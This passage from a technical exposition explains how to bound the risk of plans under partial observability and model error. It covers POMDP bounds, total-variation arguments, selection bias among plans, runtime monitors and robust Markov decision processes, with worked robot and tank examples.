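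| Refuelling, 20 by 20 | 6,834 | 0.328 | 0.999 | 1,356 s | 0.999 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The rock-sampling problem took under 3 seconds, while the largest refuelling problem, which has about as many states, ended with an almost uninformative upper bound.

No algorithm can close the gap between the bounds in every POMDP. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 proof that the highest probability of reaching a target can't be approximated in general, even to within 1/3. It then identifies a class of problems where both bounds converge. In these problems, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The ledge belongs to this class if the robot can see its own position and the ice neither forms nor melts, but not if ice could form unnoticed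 during the walk.

### Which bound a safety check needs

If the targets are the unsafe states, the algorithm of Ho and colleagues looks for the policy most likely to reach them. A safety check has to use the upper bound, because it covers every policy, but only the lower bound has a convergence proof. The lower bound and its accompanying policy just show a way to reach the unsafe states.

A limit on the worst policy is useful when an adversary chooses the actions. In the message protocol, the result shows that no cheating strategy gives the recipient an unfair advantage with probability above 0.125. In the ledge example, such a limit is useless because some policy walks on ice.

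An operator can instead make the goal the target and treat unsafe states as dead ends. The lower bound then limits the risk of a policy the agent can follow. On a 10-by-10 grid, for example, the lower bound was 0.773, so the risk was at most 22.7%, counting runs that never reach the goal. The agent should carry out the whole plan behind the best vector. Ho and colleagues instead have it pick the best vector again at each belief, but without a discount, a tie between "go" and "wait, then go" could make it wait forever.

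If the operator has a policy with finite memory, she can check it without computing beliefs. The hidden state $s$ and the policy's memory $m$ together form a Markov chain, so a certificate can be a function $u(s,m)$ that satisfies the same inequality as in a fully observed problem. The risk from the start is then at most $\sum_s b_0(s)\,u(s,m_0)$, where $b_0$ is the initial belief and $m_0$ the initial memory. Bounding the risk of a given policy is often practical, even though finding a good policy for a POMDP may be intractable.

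An operator who accepts no risk can ignore the probabilities and track only which states remain possible. The methods for guaranteed avoidance then apply to sets of states, although a model with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ such sets. *Revelations* (2024) gives a related result for fully observed models. If $\beta$ is the smallest positive transition probability, then either some policy is certain to avoid the unsafe states, or every policy enters one with probability at least $\beta^n$. The paper extends this kind of argument to sets of possible states.

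### Counting the probability that the search leaves out

Computing a full belief at every step can itself be too slow. Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, obtain bounds from only some of the states and observations, for problems with a finite horizon $T$. The planner multiplies the model's probabilities along each trajectory it examines. Let $m_t$ be the total probability of the trajectories it has kept up to step $t$, and let $\bar V$ be their contribution to the expected reward. For a fixed policy, the true value in the model is at most

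$$\bar V + V_{\max,0}\,(1 - m_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} V_{\max,t+1}\,(m_t - m_{t+1}),$$

where $V_{\max,t}$ is the most that the agent could earn from step $t$ onwards. Each term takes the probability lost at one step and assigns it the best possible outcome. The lower bound assigns it the worst.

Risk is always between 0 and 1, so the formula reduces to the earlier calculation for unexpanded states. The risk is at least $p_F$, the probability traced to unsafe states, and at most $p_F + (1 - m_T)$.

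Suppose the planner has examined every case except the one where the ledge is icy but the sensor reports no ice. The examined cases have a total probability of 96%, and those that end in a fall account for 1.44%. The missing case has a probability of 4%, so the total risk lies between 1.44% and 5.44%, and the plan fails a 5% risk budget because of that case. If the planner can show that no walk has a risk above 30%, the missing case adds at most $0.04 \times 0.3 = 1.2\%$, and the upper bound drops to 2.64%, which is the true risk.

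The bounds hold for any choice of states and observations, even a badly chosen sample. They also cover whatever the agent does after an observation the planner skipped, since the upper bound counts that case as a failure.

The conference version, *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman), has a looser formula that adds the omitted probability again at every remaining step. Repeated counting makes sense for a reward that the agent can earn repeatedly, but a robot can fall only once. With 4% missing throughout a 20-step walk, the looser formula would add 80 percentage points to the risk instead of 4.

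Barenboim and Indelman added their bounds to POMCP and DESPOT, two planners that sample possible futures, and measured reward instead of risk. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. Over 15 steps, POMCP scored −5.59 on average, while a version that used the bounds to guide its search and choose its actions scored 1.53. In a navigation problem, the same version did worse than POMCP, scoring 61.2 against 68.5. On Laser Tag, a much larger problem, choosing actions by the bounds did not help, even over 5 steps.

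Safety checks are harder over long horizons. A planner that keeps 99% of the probability at each step loses 4.9% after 5 steps and 14% after 15. With a 5% risk limit, it could approve almost no plan longer than five steps unless it had a tighter bound on the risk from the discarded cases.

Later work extends the approach to other simplifications. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) compares the bounds of competing actions in a simplified problem. The planner can identify the best action if the bounds don't overlap; otherwise, it has to refine the simplification. These guarantees also concern expected reward, so "safe" in the title doesn't mean a low risk of catastrophe.

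### Searching under a risk budget

A chance constraint limits the risk a planner can take while maximising reward. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019) states the safety requirement this way, limiting the probability of reaching unsafe states either at a given time or at all times. RAO*, a 2016 planner, searches over beliefs under a chance constraint.

The constraint complicates the search because the actions chosen after different observations share one risk budget. On the ledge, walking after a report of no ice uses 2.64 percentage points of the 5% budget. Walking after a report of ice would use another 4.96, so the robot can't walk in both cases. The planner therefore can't choose the best action for each belief separately, as an ordinary backup does. It has to compare whole policies, and it can discard a partial policy as soon as a lower bound on its risk exceeds the budget.

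A risk budget that applies only at the start can permit strange plans. For example, a robot that walks only when its sensor reports ice has a total risk of 4.96%, which is within the budget because such reports are uncommon. But once the sensor has reported ice, the risk of walking is 21%. An operator who objects to this also needs to limit the risk after each observation.

*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) takes a simpler approach that works with existing planners. It replaces each step's expected cost with its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. The paper formally links CVaR to chance constraints. For example, suppose a failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0. If a step fails with probability $p \le \alpha$, its CVaR is $p/\alpha$, so limiting one limits the other. Because the limit applies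 only to single steps, a certificate would still need a bound for the whole trajectory. The paper warns that the single-step measure may understate the trajectory's risk when costs at different steps are strongly correlated.

### When the sensor model is wrong

All of these methods take the observation probabilities from the model. Suppose the robot's sensor has aged and now detects ice only 40% of the time instead of 80%, while everything in the model about falling is still correct. The probability that the ledge is icy and the sensor reports it as ice-free is now 12%, not 4%. The plan's actual risk is 5.04%, slightly over budget, although the planner computed the risk under its model exactly, as 2.64%, with no search gap.

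The error also affects the robot's belief during the walk. After a report of no ice, the robot puts the chance of ice at 5.3%, but it is really 14.3%. The robot also underestimates the risk of walking, computing 3.5% instead of 6.0%. Rechecking the plan before each step doesn't help here, because each check starts from a wrong belief.

Further readings may make the robot more confident without making it more accurate. If the original sensor reports no ice three times and the model treats the errors as independent, the belief in ice drops to 0.27%. But if the sensor misses clear ice every time for the same reason, the second and third readings add no information, and the chance of ice is still 5.3%, about 19 times the robot's belief. Errors in the transition probabilities also affect the belief, because every update uses them.

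*Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2023) bounds the effect on a policy's value of replacing one observation model with another that takes less computation. It derives the bounds, which hold with high probability, from the total variation distance between the two models at sampled states. This works when the simplification is deliberate, because the planner then has both models. If an ice sensor has aged, the engineer has only a model of how it used to behave. To find out how often it now misses ice, she needs readings from ledges whose condition she has checked by other means.

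## How model error changes the true risk

The aged ice sensor raised the plan's risk from 2.64% to 5.04%, even though the planner searched its model correctly. The amount a wrong model can shift the risk depends on the size of its error at each step and the number of steps in the plan.

A common measure of the error in one step is the total variation distance. For the model's distribution $p$ over next states and the true environment's distribution $q$, it is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event:

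$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |p(s') - q(s')| = 1 - \sum_{s'} \min\{p(s'), q(s')\}.$$

The last sum is the overlap of the two distributions. Suppose the true chance of falling off the ledge is 0.006 per step, while the model's estimate is 0.001. Both distributions assign a probability of at least 0.001 to a fall and at least 0.994 to a safe step, so they overlap by 0.995 and the distance between them is 0.005.

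### A bound on the change in risk

Take a fixed policy, and suppose the distance is at most $\epsilon$ in every state that the policy can reach in the model. Then its risk over $T$ steps in the true environment, $\rho_E$, and its risk in the model, $\rho_M$, satisfy

$$|\rho_E - \rho_M| \;\le\; 1 - (1-\epsilon)^T \;\le\; T\epsilon.$$

Suppose two robots follow the same policy from the same start, one in the model and one in the true environment. While they are in the same state, the distributions of their next states overlap by at least $1-\epsilon$, so their random draws can be paired to move them to the same state with at least that probability. They therefore stay together for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^T$, and in those runs either both enter an unsafe state or neither does. Only the remaining runs can make the two risks differ, so the difference is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$.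 Adding up the chance of separating at each step gives the simpler limit $T\epsilon$.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the same result about overlap and uses it to bound errors in expected reward.

On the ledge, the true risk is $1 - 0.994^{20}$, or 11.3%, not 2.0%. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the formula limits the change to 9.5 percentage points, close to the actual change of 9.4. The simpler limit of 10 points is nearly as good for a short walk. Over 300 steps, however, the simpler limit is 150 points, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 100. The formula gives 77.8 points, and the actual change is 57.6. Lobel and Parr find the same flaw in older proofs, which count another $\epsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced.

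An engineer who knows $\epsilon$ can add this allowance to the planner's upper bound and compare the sum with the budget. For the ledge, the model risk of 1.98% leaves 3.02 percentage points of a 5% budget, so $\epsilon$ can be at most about 0.0015. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the allowance alone exceeds the budget for any plan longer than 10 steps, so the operator could not approve such a plan on this basis, even if its risk in the model were zero.

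The result descends from the "simulation lemma" in Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), which shows that an agent can learn to act well in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. The lemma limits the error in each transition probability separately. Its proof sets aside runs that use a very unlikely transition, since they contribute little. In all other runs, a small absolute error is also a small relative error. This is enough to prove the polynomial bound, but it makes a poor certificate because the model would have to be extremely accurate. For the ledge's 22 states and 20 steps, the proof's constants would require every transition probability to be correct to within about $4 \times 10^{-12}$ to keep the change in risk below one point. The total variation version requires $\epsilon = 0.0005$.

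The formula is the best possible when only $\epsilon$ is known. Lobel and Parr show this with two systems that differ at one state. In the first system, that state leads only to itself. In the second, it leads to a different state with probability $\epsilon$. If reaching the different state is catastrophic, the risk over $T$ steps is zero in the first system and exactly $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$ in the second. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements must come from how the model is learned, not from a tighter analysis of the gap.

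An engineer who does know more can often do better. The proof in that paper starts by writing the difference in value exactly, as a sum of one-step prediction errors. For risk, the same step gives

$$\rho_E - \rho_M = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{s'} \big(P_E(s' \mid s_t) - P_M(s' \mid s_t)\big)\, r_M(s')\Big],$$

where $P_E$ and $P_M$ are the transition probabilities under the policy in the true environment and in the model, $r_M(s')$ is the model's risk from $s'$ over the steps that remain, and the average is over runs in the true environment. Total variation assumes the worst about each error, namely that the misplaced probability belongs to a catastrophe and the model gave it to a perfectly safe state. The aged sensor was less harmful than that. It misses ice 40 percentage points more often than the model says, and ice is present 20% of the time, so the model misplaces 8% of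 the probability. But each misplaced case sends the robot onto ice with a 30% risk, where the model expected it to take the safe inland path. The increase in risk is therefore $0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 2.4\%$, which is the difference between 2.64% and 5.04%.

Total variation also ignores how close two states are. In continuous space, two predictions a millimetre apart may not overlap at all, so methods for continuous dynamics usually measure the error as a distance.

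### Errors count where the policy goes

A single $\epsilon$ for all states is wasteful if the model is bad in only a few places. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Write $\epsilon(s)$ for the total variation distance in state $s$. The two-robot argument then gives, for risk,

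$$|\rho_E - \rho_M| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_M\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \epsilon(s_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the model is accurate to 0.0005 on 18 steps of the ledge but only to 0.02 on two steps around a crumbling corner. Using $\epsilon = 0.02$ for all 20 steps would give an allowance of 33 points. Adding up the errors of each step instead gives $18 \times 0.0005 + 2 \times 0.02 = 0.049$, or 4.9 points. The corner accounts for 4 of those points, so the engineer would gain most from taking more measurements there.

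The average is over runs in the model, so the planner can compute it even though the model is wrong. Using the model's runs is valid because the bound counts a run as lost once the real and modelled robots separate, wherever the real robot goes next. The planner still can't compute the errors $\epsilon(s)$, which have to come from measurements of the true environment.

### More search leaves the error in place

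The next table follows the planner as it searches for the risk of the 20-step walk, whose true value is 11.3%.

| Search so far | Bounds on risk in the model | Upper bound plus the allowance for $\epsilon = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 100% |
| Brief | 1% to 9% | 18.5% |
| Longer | 1.5% to 4% | 13.5% |
| Finished | 1.98% | 11.5% |

From the second row on, the model's bounds exclude the true risk, and further search only narrows them around the wrong value. The values in the last column stay above the true risk in every row. They fall as the search gap closes, but cannot go below 9.5%.

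Brázdil and colleagues give bounds that are certain to hold only if the planner knows the transition probabilities exactly. They consider this assumption common and valid for formally defined protocols, but much less so for real systems with difficult dynamics. For those systems, their sampling version gives bounds that hold only with high probability. A communication protocol that tosses a fair coin has a probability of one half by design, but the probabilities at a physical ledge are not set by design.

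Model error can also make a search heuristic overestimate the remaining cost. The earlier grid example used an admissible heuristic, the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. Suppose the true warehouse also has a conveyor belt that the heuristic's designer didn't know about. A* has found a direct path that costs 12. It has also reached a cell $n$ at a cost of 2, and the heuristic puts $n$ 11 cells from the goal, so $f(n) = 13$. The belt starts at $n$ and takes the robot to the goal at a cost of 6. A* selects the goal before it explores $n$ and returns the direct path as optimal, although the best path costs 8. This happens even if the planner would have discovered the belt by exploring $n$.

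An unexpected obstacle would not have caused this problem, because obstacles only raise the remaining cost, so the heuristic would still underestimate it. In general, a lower bound stays valid when the true value is higher than the model predicts. A safety check relies on an upper bound on risk, which stays valid if the environment is safer than the model predicts but fails if it is more dangerous.

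Bounds at the edge of the search are just as vulnerable to model error, except for the trivial bound of 1, which holds in every environment. In the earlier example of an unfinished search, a bound of 0.2 on the risk from the unexpanded states brought the total to 1.2%, within the 2% budget. If that bound came from the model and the true risk from those states is 0.6, the total is 2.6%, even if every transition the search examined was correct.

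### Plans without a fixed end

As $T$ grows, $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$ approaches 1, so the basic formula says nothing about an unlimited horizon. The visit-weighted version can still help if the policy eventually finishes. Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the robot reaches the goal or an unsafe state. If the error is at most $\epsilon$ in every state before that, then

$$|\rho_E - \rho_M| \le \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_M[\tau].$$

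A robot on a narrow platform is waiting for a lift. In the model, the lift arrives with probability 0.01 at each step, so the robot waits 100 steps on average, and waiting is safe. In the true environment, at each step the lift arrives with probability 0.0095 and the robot falls with probability 0.0005. The error is only 0.0005 per step, but the total risk of falling is $0.0005/0.01 = 5\%$, exactly the limit that the formula gives.

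Hansson and Wahlberg find the same amplification in a certificate for cost. If a policy is greedy for an approximate value function, its extra cost is the expected sum, over its steps, of how much worse each chosen action is than the best one. An error in the value of a state can therefore add to the cost every time the policy visits that state, but has no effect if the policy can't reach it. If the value function is off by at most $e$ everywhere, a single decision can lose at most $2e$, because the chosen action may look better than it is by $e$ and the best one worse by $e$. The extra cost is then at most $2e\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$, where $\tau$ is the number of steps.

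They use a chain of states to show that neither factor can be reduced. In each state, one action leads to the goal in two steps at no cost, and the other moves along the chain at a cost slightly below $2e$. Suppose $e = 1$ and that cost is 1.9. The value function estimates the remaining cost as 1 after the free action and $-1$ at the next state of the chain, when both are actually 0. The estimated total is then $1.9 - 1 = 0.9$ for continuing and 1 for the free action, so the agent, which picks the lower total, continues every time. On a chain of 100 states it incurs a cost of 190 in 101 steps, when it could have reached the goal at no cost. The limit is 202, and a longer chain with a cost per move closer to 2 comes as near to the limit as desired.

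The example needs errors in both directions. Hansson and Wahlberg prove that the factor 2 becomes 1 if the value function is too high everywhere or too low everywhere. This slightly favours planners that keep sound bounds, although a bound that is sound in the model may be on the wrong side of the true value in the environment.

Their certificate also has a term for model mismatch. Some planners replace a random disturbance with one typical value, such as the average wind strength. Let $\delta$ be the largest resulting error in the average value of the next state. The extra cost is at most $2(e+\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[\tau]$. The proof uses nothing about the replacement except the size of this error, so it should also apply to a planner with wrong transition probabilities.

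When every step costs 1, the expected time is at most $V^\star/(1 - 2(e+\delta))$, where $V^\star$ is the shortest expected time any policy can achieve. In the paper's example, $V^\star = 20$ and $e = 0.02$, so the limit is 20.83 steps without mismatch. A mismatch of 0.03 raises it to 22.2, and a mismatch of 0.43 raises it to 200. Once $e + \delta$ reaches one half, the agent may never arrive.

Unlike the limit on risk above, these limits refer to times in the true environment, so the engineer can't get them from the model alone. The paper also leaves the bounds on $e$ and $\delta$ to outside analysis or validation. It covers only cost, and a policy with a low expected cost may still have a high risk.

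### Transitions missing from the model

Over an unlimited horizon, a tiny model error can change the risk from zero to 100% if the model omits a possible transition. Kearns and Singh describe a process with two states. At each step, it moves from the first state to the second with a small probability $\Delta$, and it never leaves the second. If the second state is a catastrophe and the model sets $\Delta$ to zero, the risk in the model is zero over any horizon. But if the true $\Delta$ is one in a million, the true risk is 0.002% over 20 steps, 63% over a million steps and 100% over an unlimited horizon.

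In the model, the agent never leaves the first state, so the expected time $\mathbb{E}_M[\tau]$ is infinite. The limit $\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_M[\tau]$ is therefore also infinite and provides no false assurance of safety.

Even when the expected time is finite, it can be long enough for a tiny error to change the risk greatly. The slow state from the discussion of value iteration has a safe exit and an unsafe exit, each with a probability of $10^{-7}$ per step. Its risk is 0.5, and the agent stays for 5 million steps on average. An error of $10^{-7}$ could move all of one exit's probability to the other, which would make the risk 0 or 1. The formula correctly allows a change of $10^{-7} \times 5{,}000{,}000 = 0.5$.

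Relative errors change the risk much less. If each exit's probability is correct to within 10%, the risk stays between 45% and 55%, however slowly the system leaves the state. A limit on relative error also rules out transitions that the model considers impossible, since 10% of zero is zero. But an engineer who claims such a limit must know which transitions are impossible, and she can't learn this from observation alone. Three million steps without a catastrophe would support only an upper limit of about one in a million per step, with 95% confidence. She needs a physical reason, such as a railing that the robot is too heavy to climb. Otherwise, she should certify a limited horizon and renew the certificate with new measurements when that horizon ends.

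### Choosing the plan that looks safest

The formulas so far concern one policy. A planner compares many, and picking the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to understate its true risk. Suppose the planner has 100 plans, each with a true risk of 5%. The model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each estimate is right on average, but the planner picks the lowest, and the lowest of 100 such errors averages about $-2.5$ points. The chosen plan therefore has an estimated risk of about 2.5% on average, half its true risk.

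The effect grows with the number of plans. The last column shows how often at least one plan would pass a 3% budget, even though none should.

| Plans compared | Average risk shown by the safest-looking plan | Chance that some plan appears to be below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 2% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | almost 100% |

This example is somewhat extreme because it assumes equal true risks and independent errors. If the true risks of the 100 plans also vary, with a standard deviation of one point around 5%, the chosen plan has an average estimated risk of about 1.5% and an average true risk of about 3.2%. It is safer than the average plan, but only half of the apparent improvement is real. Plans that share part of their route also share the errors for that part, and those errors can't favour one of these plans over another.

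Ordinary confidence limits don't solve the problem. For a single plan chosen in advance, adding 1.64 percentage points to the estimated risk gives an upper limit that holds with 95% confidence. When a search picks the plan with the lowest estimate from the 100 equally risky plans, this limit averages about 4.1% and is below the true risk in 99.4% of searches.

The engineer needs a limit that holds for all the plans at once. She can get one by allowing each of the 100 limits a 0.05% chance of being wrong, so that the chance of any being wrong is at most 5%. This requires adding 3.29 percentage points to each estimate. The limit for the chosen plan then averages 5.8%, and it is valid however the planner made its choice. The addition grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching 5.3 points for a million. Learning theorists call an argument that covers all candidates together a uniform convergence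 argument. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* uses such arguments, which are standard in supervised learning, to analyse a planner that samples from its model.

The total variation formula holds for every plan, however many there are, because $\epsilon$ describes the transitions and not the plans. Lobel and Parr state their bound for every policy, so it applies to whichever one the search selects. They also show that the best policy in the model can be worse than the best policy in the true environment by at most twice the bound for a single policy. With $\epsilon = 0.005$ on a 20-step walk, the chosen plan's true risk is at most 9.5 points above its computed risk, and at most 19.1 points above the true risk of the safest plan available.

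This protection requires $\epsilon$ to hold in every state that any candidate plan can reach. Engineers usually have the most data about the routes robots normally take, but a search may select an unusual route because the model is too optimistic there.

A simpler remedy is to test the chosen plan on data that played no part in choosing it. The new estimate is right on average because the plan was chosen before the test. If the plan fails and the planner proposes another, however, the engineer is selecting again and must allow for the number of tests.

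### Checking the model during execution

An operator can also look for signs of model error while the plan runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automatically derives runtime checks, called monitors, from the model and proves them correct. Its models combine software decisions with continuous physical motion and specify what may happen, but not how likely it is.

Their running example is a tank that must not overflow. Say it holds 10 litres and now contains 9.5, and the controller sets the inflow once per second. The verified model then permits an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces monitors for different moments of the cycle:

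- The controller monitor compares the chosen inflow with the permitted range before the valve moves. If the choice is outside the range, a verified fallback action replaces it.
- The model monitor compares the measured water level with the level that the model predicted from the previous measurement.
- The prediction monitor assumes that the true behaviour may deviate from the model by a stated amount, and checks whether the tank could overflow before the next cycle.

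Suppose a worn valve lets in 0.2 litres per second more than the controller requests. The controller requests 0.5, which the controller monitor accepts. The model predicts that the tank will contain 10 litres a second later, but 0.7 litres flow in, 0.2 more than the tank can hold. The model monitor detects the mismatch only after the tank has overflowed. A prediction monitor that allowed for a deviation of 0.2 would have rejected any request above 0.3, keeping the level from exceeding 10 litres. If the valve let in an extra 0.4 instead, that monitor would still accept a request of 0.3, and the tank would overflow.

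Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a safety guarantee requires a bound on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Without one, the fallback action can only reduce the damage. The monitors replace the assumption that the model is exact with the weaker assumption that its error is bounded. This is an improvement, but someone still has to justify the bound. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors don't show the full state.

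A model with probabilities is harder to check, because a single observation seldom contradicts it. A robot has a 98% chance of completing the ledge walk if the model is right, and an 89% chance if the true risk of falling is 0.006 per step. A safe arrival is therefore almost no evidence either way, and the first clear sign of trouble may be a fall. Over 100 walks, the operator would expect 2 falls if the model were right and about 11 at the higher risk. Seeing 11 falls would be strong evidence against the model, but she would have lost 11 robots by then.

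Harmless near misses can give an earlier warning. Suppose the model predicts a small slip on 1% of steps, but the true rate is 6%. If the model were right, an alarm that sounds at the second slip would be false in only 1.7% of 20-step walks. At the true rate, it would sound in only 34% of walks that last the full 20 steps, and sometimes too late to be useful. The alarm also helps only if slips and falls have the same cause.

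In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give an agent several models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The agent takes an action only if it is safe in all the remaining models, so it is cautious even before it observes a mismatch. It drops a model when an observation contradicts it. For example, a car's brakes may deliver 50%, 75% or 100% of their normal force. The car first keeps a distance that would be enough at 50%. It then brakes gently to measure how strongly it slows down, and can follow more closely if this rules out the weaker models. One version of the algorithm favours actions that distinguish between the models. If every wrong model can always be exposed by some action that is safe in all the models, the agent eventually discards all the wrong ones.

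In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the method had no safety violations, avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method by Fulton and colleagues, and earned a higher reward. The result supports the theory under favourable conditions, because the experiments deliberately included the true model among the candidates.

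The safety theorem also assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model. No observation can contradict that model, so it stays in the set, and every permitted action is safe in it. If the brakes deliver only 40% of their force and no model in the set reflects this, the car may follow too closely from the beginning. Its first hard braking could reveal the error and cause a crash at the same time.

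A gentler test might contradict all three models before any harm occurs, but the basic algorithm as printed doesn't handle this case safely. It permits every action that is safe in all the remaining models, and when none remain, every action meets that condition. An engineer who uses the method should therefore add a rule that switches to a fallback when no models remain. The safety of that fallback can't rest on any of the discarded models.

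## Bounds that hold for every model in a set

To guard against model error, Fulton and Platzer's agent keeps several candidate models and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. Robust planning applies the same idea to infinitely many models. The engineer specifies a model set, a collection of models that she assumes contains the true environment, and the planner computes a policy's highest risk across the set. If this worst-case risk is within the budget and the assumption holds, the true risk is within the budget too.

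A Markov decision process with a model set is called a robust Markov decision process. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat it as a game between the agent and an opponent. The agent chooses an action, the opponent chooses the probability distribution that is worst for the agent among those the set allows for that action, and the next state is drawn from that distribution.

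### Interval sets and L1 sets

An interval set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. An L1 set starts from an estimated distribution $\hat p$ and contains every distribution $q$ within a radius $r$ of it:

$$\sum_{s'} |q(s') - \hat p(s')| \;\le\; r.$$

The sum is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Probability moved from one next state to another counts twice, once at each state, so a radius of $r$ allows the opponent to move up to $r/2$.

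Suppose the estimated chance of a fall is 0.01 per step and the radius is 0.04. The worst distribution moves 0.02 of probability from the safe outcome to the fall, raising the chance of a fall to 0.03. Over ten steps, the estimated risk is $1 - 0.99^{10} = 9.6\%$ and the worst-case risk is $1 - 0.97^{10} = 26.3\%$. The error formula from the previous section gives a slightly higher limit of 27.9% because it adds a general allowance to the estimate instead of finding the worst model.

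If an action has more than two possible next states, the planner sorts them by risk. For example, a step might end in a fall (risk 1), on loose stones (risk 0.1) or on firm rock (risk 0). The probability intervals are 0.01 to 0.03 for the fall, 0.15 to 0.25 for the stones and 0.70 to 0.85 for the rock.

1. Give each outcome its lower limit. This uses up 0.86 of the probability.
2. Hand out the other 0.14, starting with the riskiest outcome. The fall gets 0.02 more and reaches its upper limit, the stones get 0.10 more and reach theirs, and the rock gets the last 0.02.
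3. Average the risks: $0.03 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 + 0.72 \times 0 = 0.055$.

For an L1 set, the planner moves $r/2$ of probability to the riskiest next state, taking it from the least risky states first. Meggendorfer and colleagues show that the number of operations for these calculations, and for similar ones on several other shapes of set, is polynomial in the size of the problem.

The certificate that a separate program can check also carries over. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the conditions on $u$ stay the same, except that the inequality must now hold for every distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))$, the set allowed in state $s$:

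$$u(s) \;\ge\; \max_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))} \; \sum_{s'} q(s')\, u(s').$$

The risk from $s$ is then at most $u(s)$ in every model in the set, because no allowed distribution can raise the average value of $u$. For each state, the checker only has to sort the next states once.

### Choosing the worst case separately for each action

The planner can handle one state at a time because the set is rectangular, meaning that the opponent's choice of distribution for one state and action does not restrict its choices for the others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how this assumption lets planners compute optimal policies with adapted versions of standard algorithms.

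Rectangularity can make the bound pessimistic, because the worst cases it combines may be impossible together. Suppose the first ten steps of the ledge are exposed to a north wind and the last ten to a south wind. The chance of a fall is 0.003 on an exposed step and 0.001 on a sheltered one. Whichever way the wind blows, the risk of the walk is

$$1 - 0.997^{10} \times 0.999^{10} = 3.9\%,$$

which is within the 5% budget. A rectangular set allows a probability of 0.003 on all twenty steps, as if the wind blew from both directions at once. The computed risk is then 5.8%, and the operator rejects a usable plan. With only two wind directions, the engineer can avoid this by computing the risk for each direction and using the larger result. This gets harder as the number of shared causes grows.

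The same problem can arise between two actions in one state. In an example by Grand-Clément, an unknown number $p$ controls both actions. The first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and otherwise to a bad one, and the second does the reverse. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a 50% chance of reaching the bad state, whatever $p$ is. But if $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1, a rectangular set allows both actions to lead to the bad state with certainty. A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the link between actions in the same state and still allows efficient computation. It wouldn't help in the wind example, because the wind links different states.

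Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that, for a large class of sets, an opponent that can change its choice at every visit to a state does no more damage than one that must choose once. For these sets, a worst-case bound therefore also covers an environment whose probabilities change during the run, as long as they stay within the set. For example, the bound still holds if ice forms and melts on the ledge while the robot is walking, provided that the intervals include both conditions.

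### An anytime algorithm for model sets

Earlier robust planners usually relied on ordinary value iteration, with its unreliable stopping rule. Meggendorfer and colleagues compute both bounds:

1. Collapse every end component, so that the agent cannot keep an upper bound high by going round in a loop.
2. Set a lower and an upper bound for each state. Risk can start from 0 and 1, while total cost needs a calculated limit on the expected number of steps.
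3. Back up both bounds. For each action, find the worst average over its set of distributions, then take the action with the best result.
4. Repeat step 3 until the gap at the start state is within the tolerance.

The bounds are correct after every round, and the gap between them eventually falls below any tolerance. As with ordinary models, an operator who wants to certify a particular policy should compute the bounds for that policy alone.

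The algorithm relies on what the paper calls the Constant-Support Assumption, under which the engineer knows which next states each action can lead to and is uncertain only about their probabilities. No distribution in the set may give a possible transition a probability of zero. The L1 set around 0.01 with a radius of 0.04 violates this assumption because it includes distributions that give a fall zero probability.

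One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong without the assumption. Let a state lead to a fall with probability $p$ and to a safe exit with probability $p^2$, and otherwise stay the same. If $p$ is positive, the eventual risk is

$$\frac{p}{p + p^2} = \frac{1}{1+p},$$

which rises towards 100% as $p$ shrinks. If $p$ is exactly zero, nothing ever happens and the risk is zero. The worst-case risk is therefore 100%, but no model in the set has that risk. End components also cause trouble, because an opponent that can remove transitions can trap the agent in part of a loop. The paper has ways to deal with this for some objectives, but not for all. The check on $u$ doesn't need the assumption. In this example, it would correctly reject any value below 1.

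An earlier program by other researchers built the whole game explicitly, with one move for every corner of every set. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of next states. On a 15-by-15 frozen lake grid, that program took 136 seconds on one version and ran out of time after 15 minutes on another. The new program took under 1 second on the first version and 2 seconds on the second. It also solved both versions of a 100-by-100 grid, in 6 and 12 seconds. Part of the difference may come from the programming languages, since the older program is in Python and the new one is in Java.

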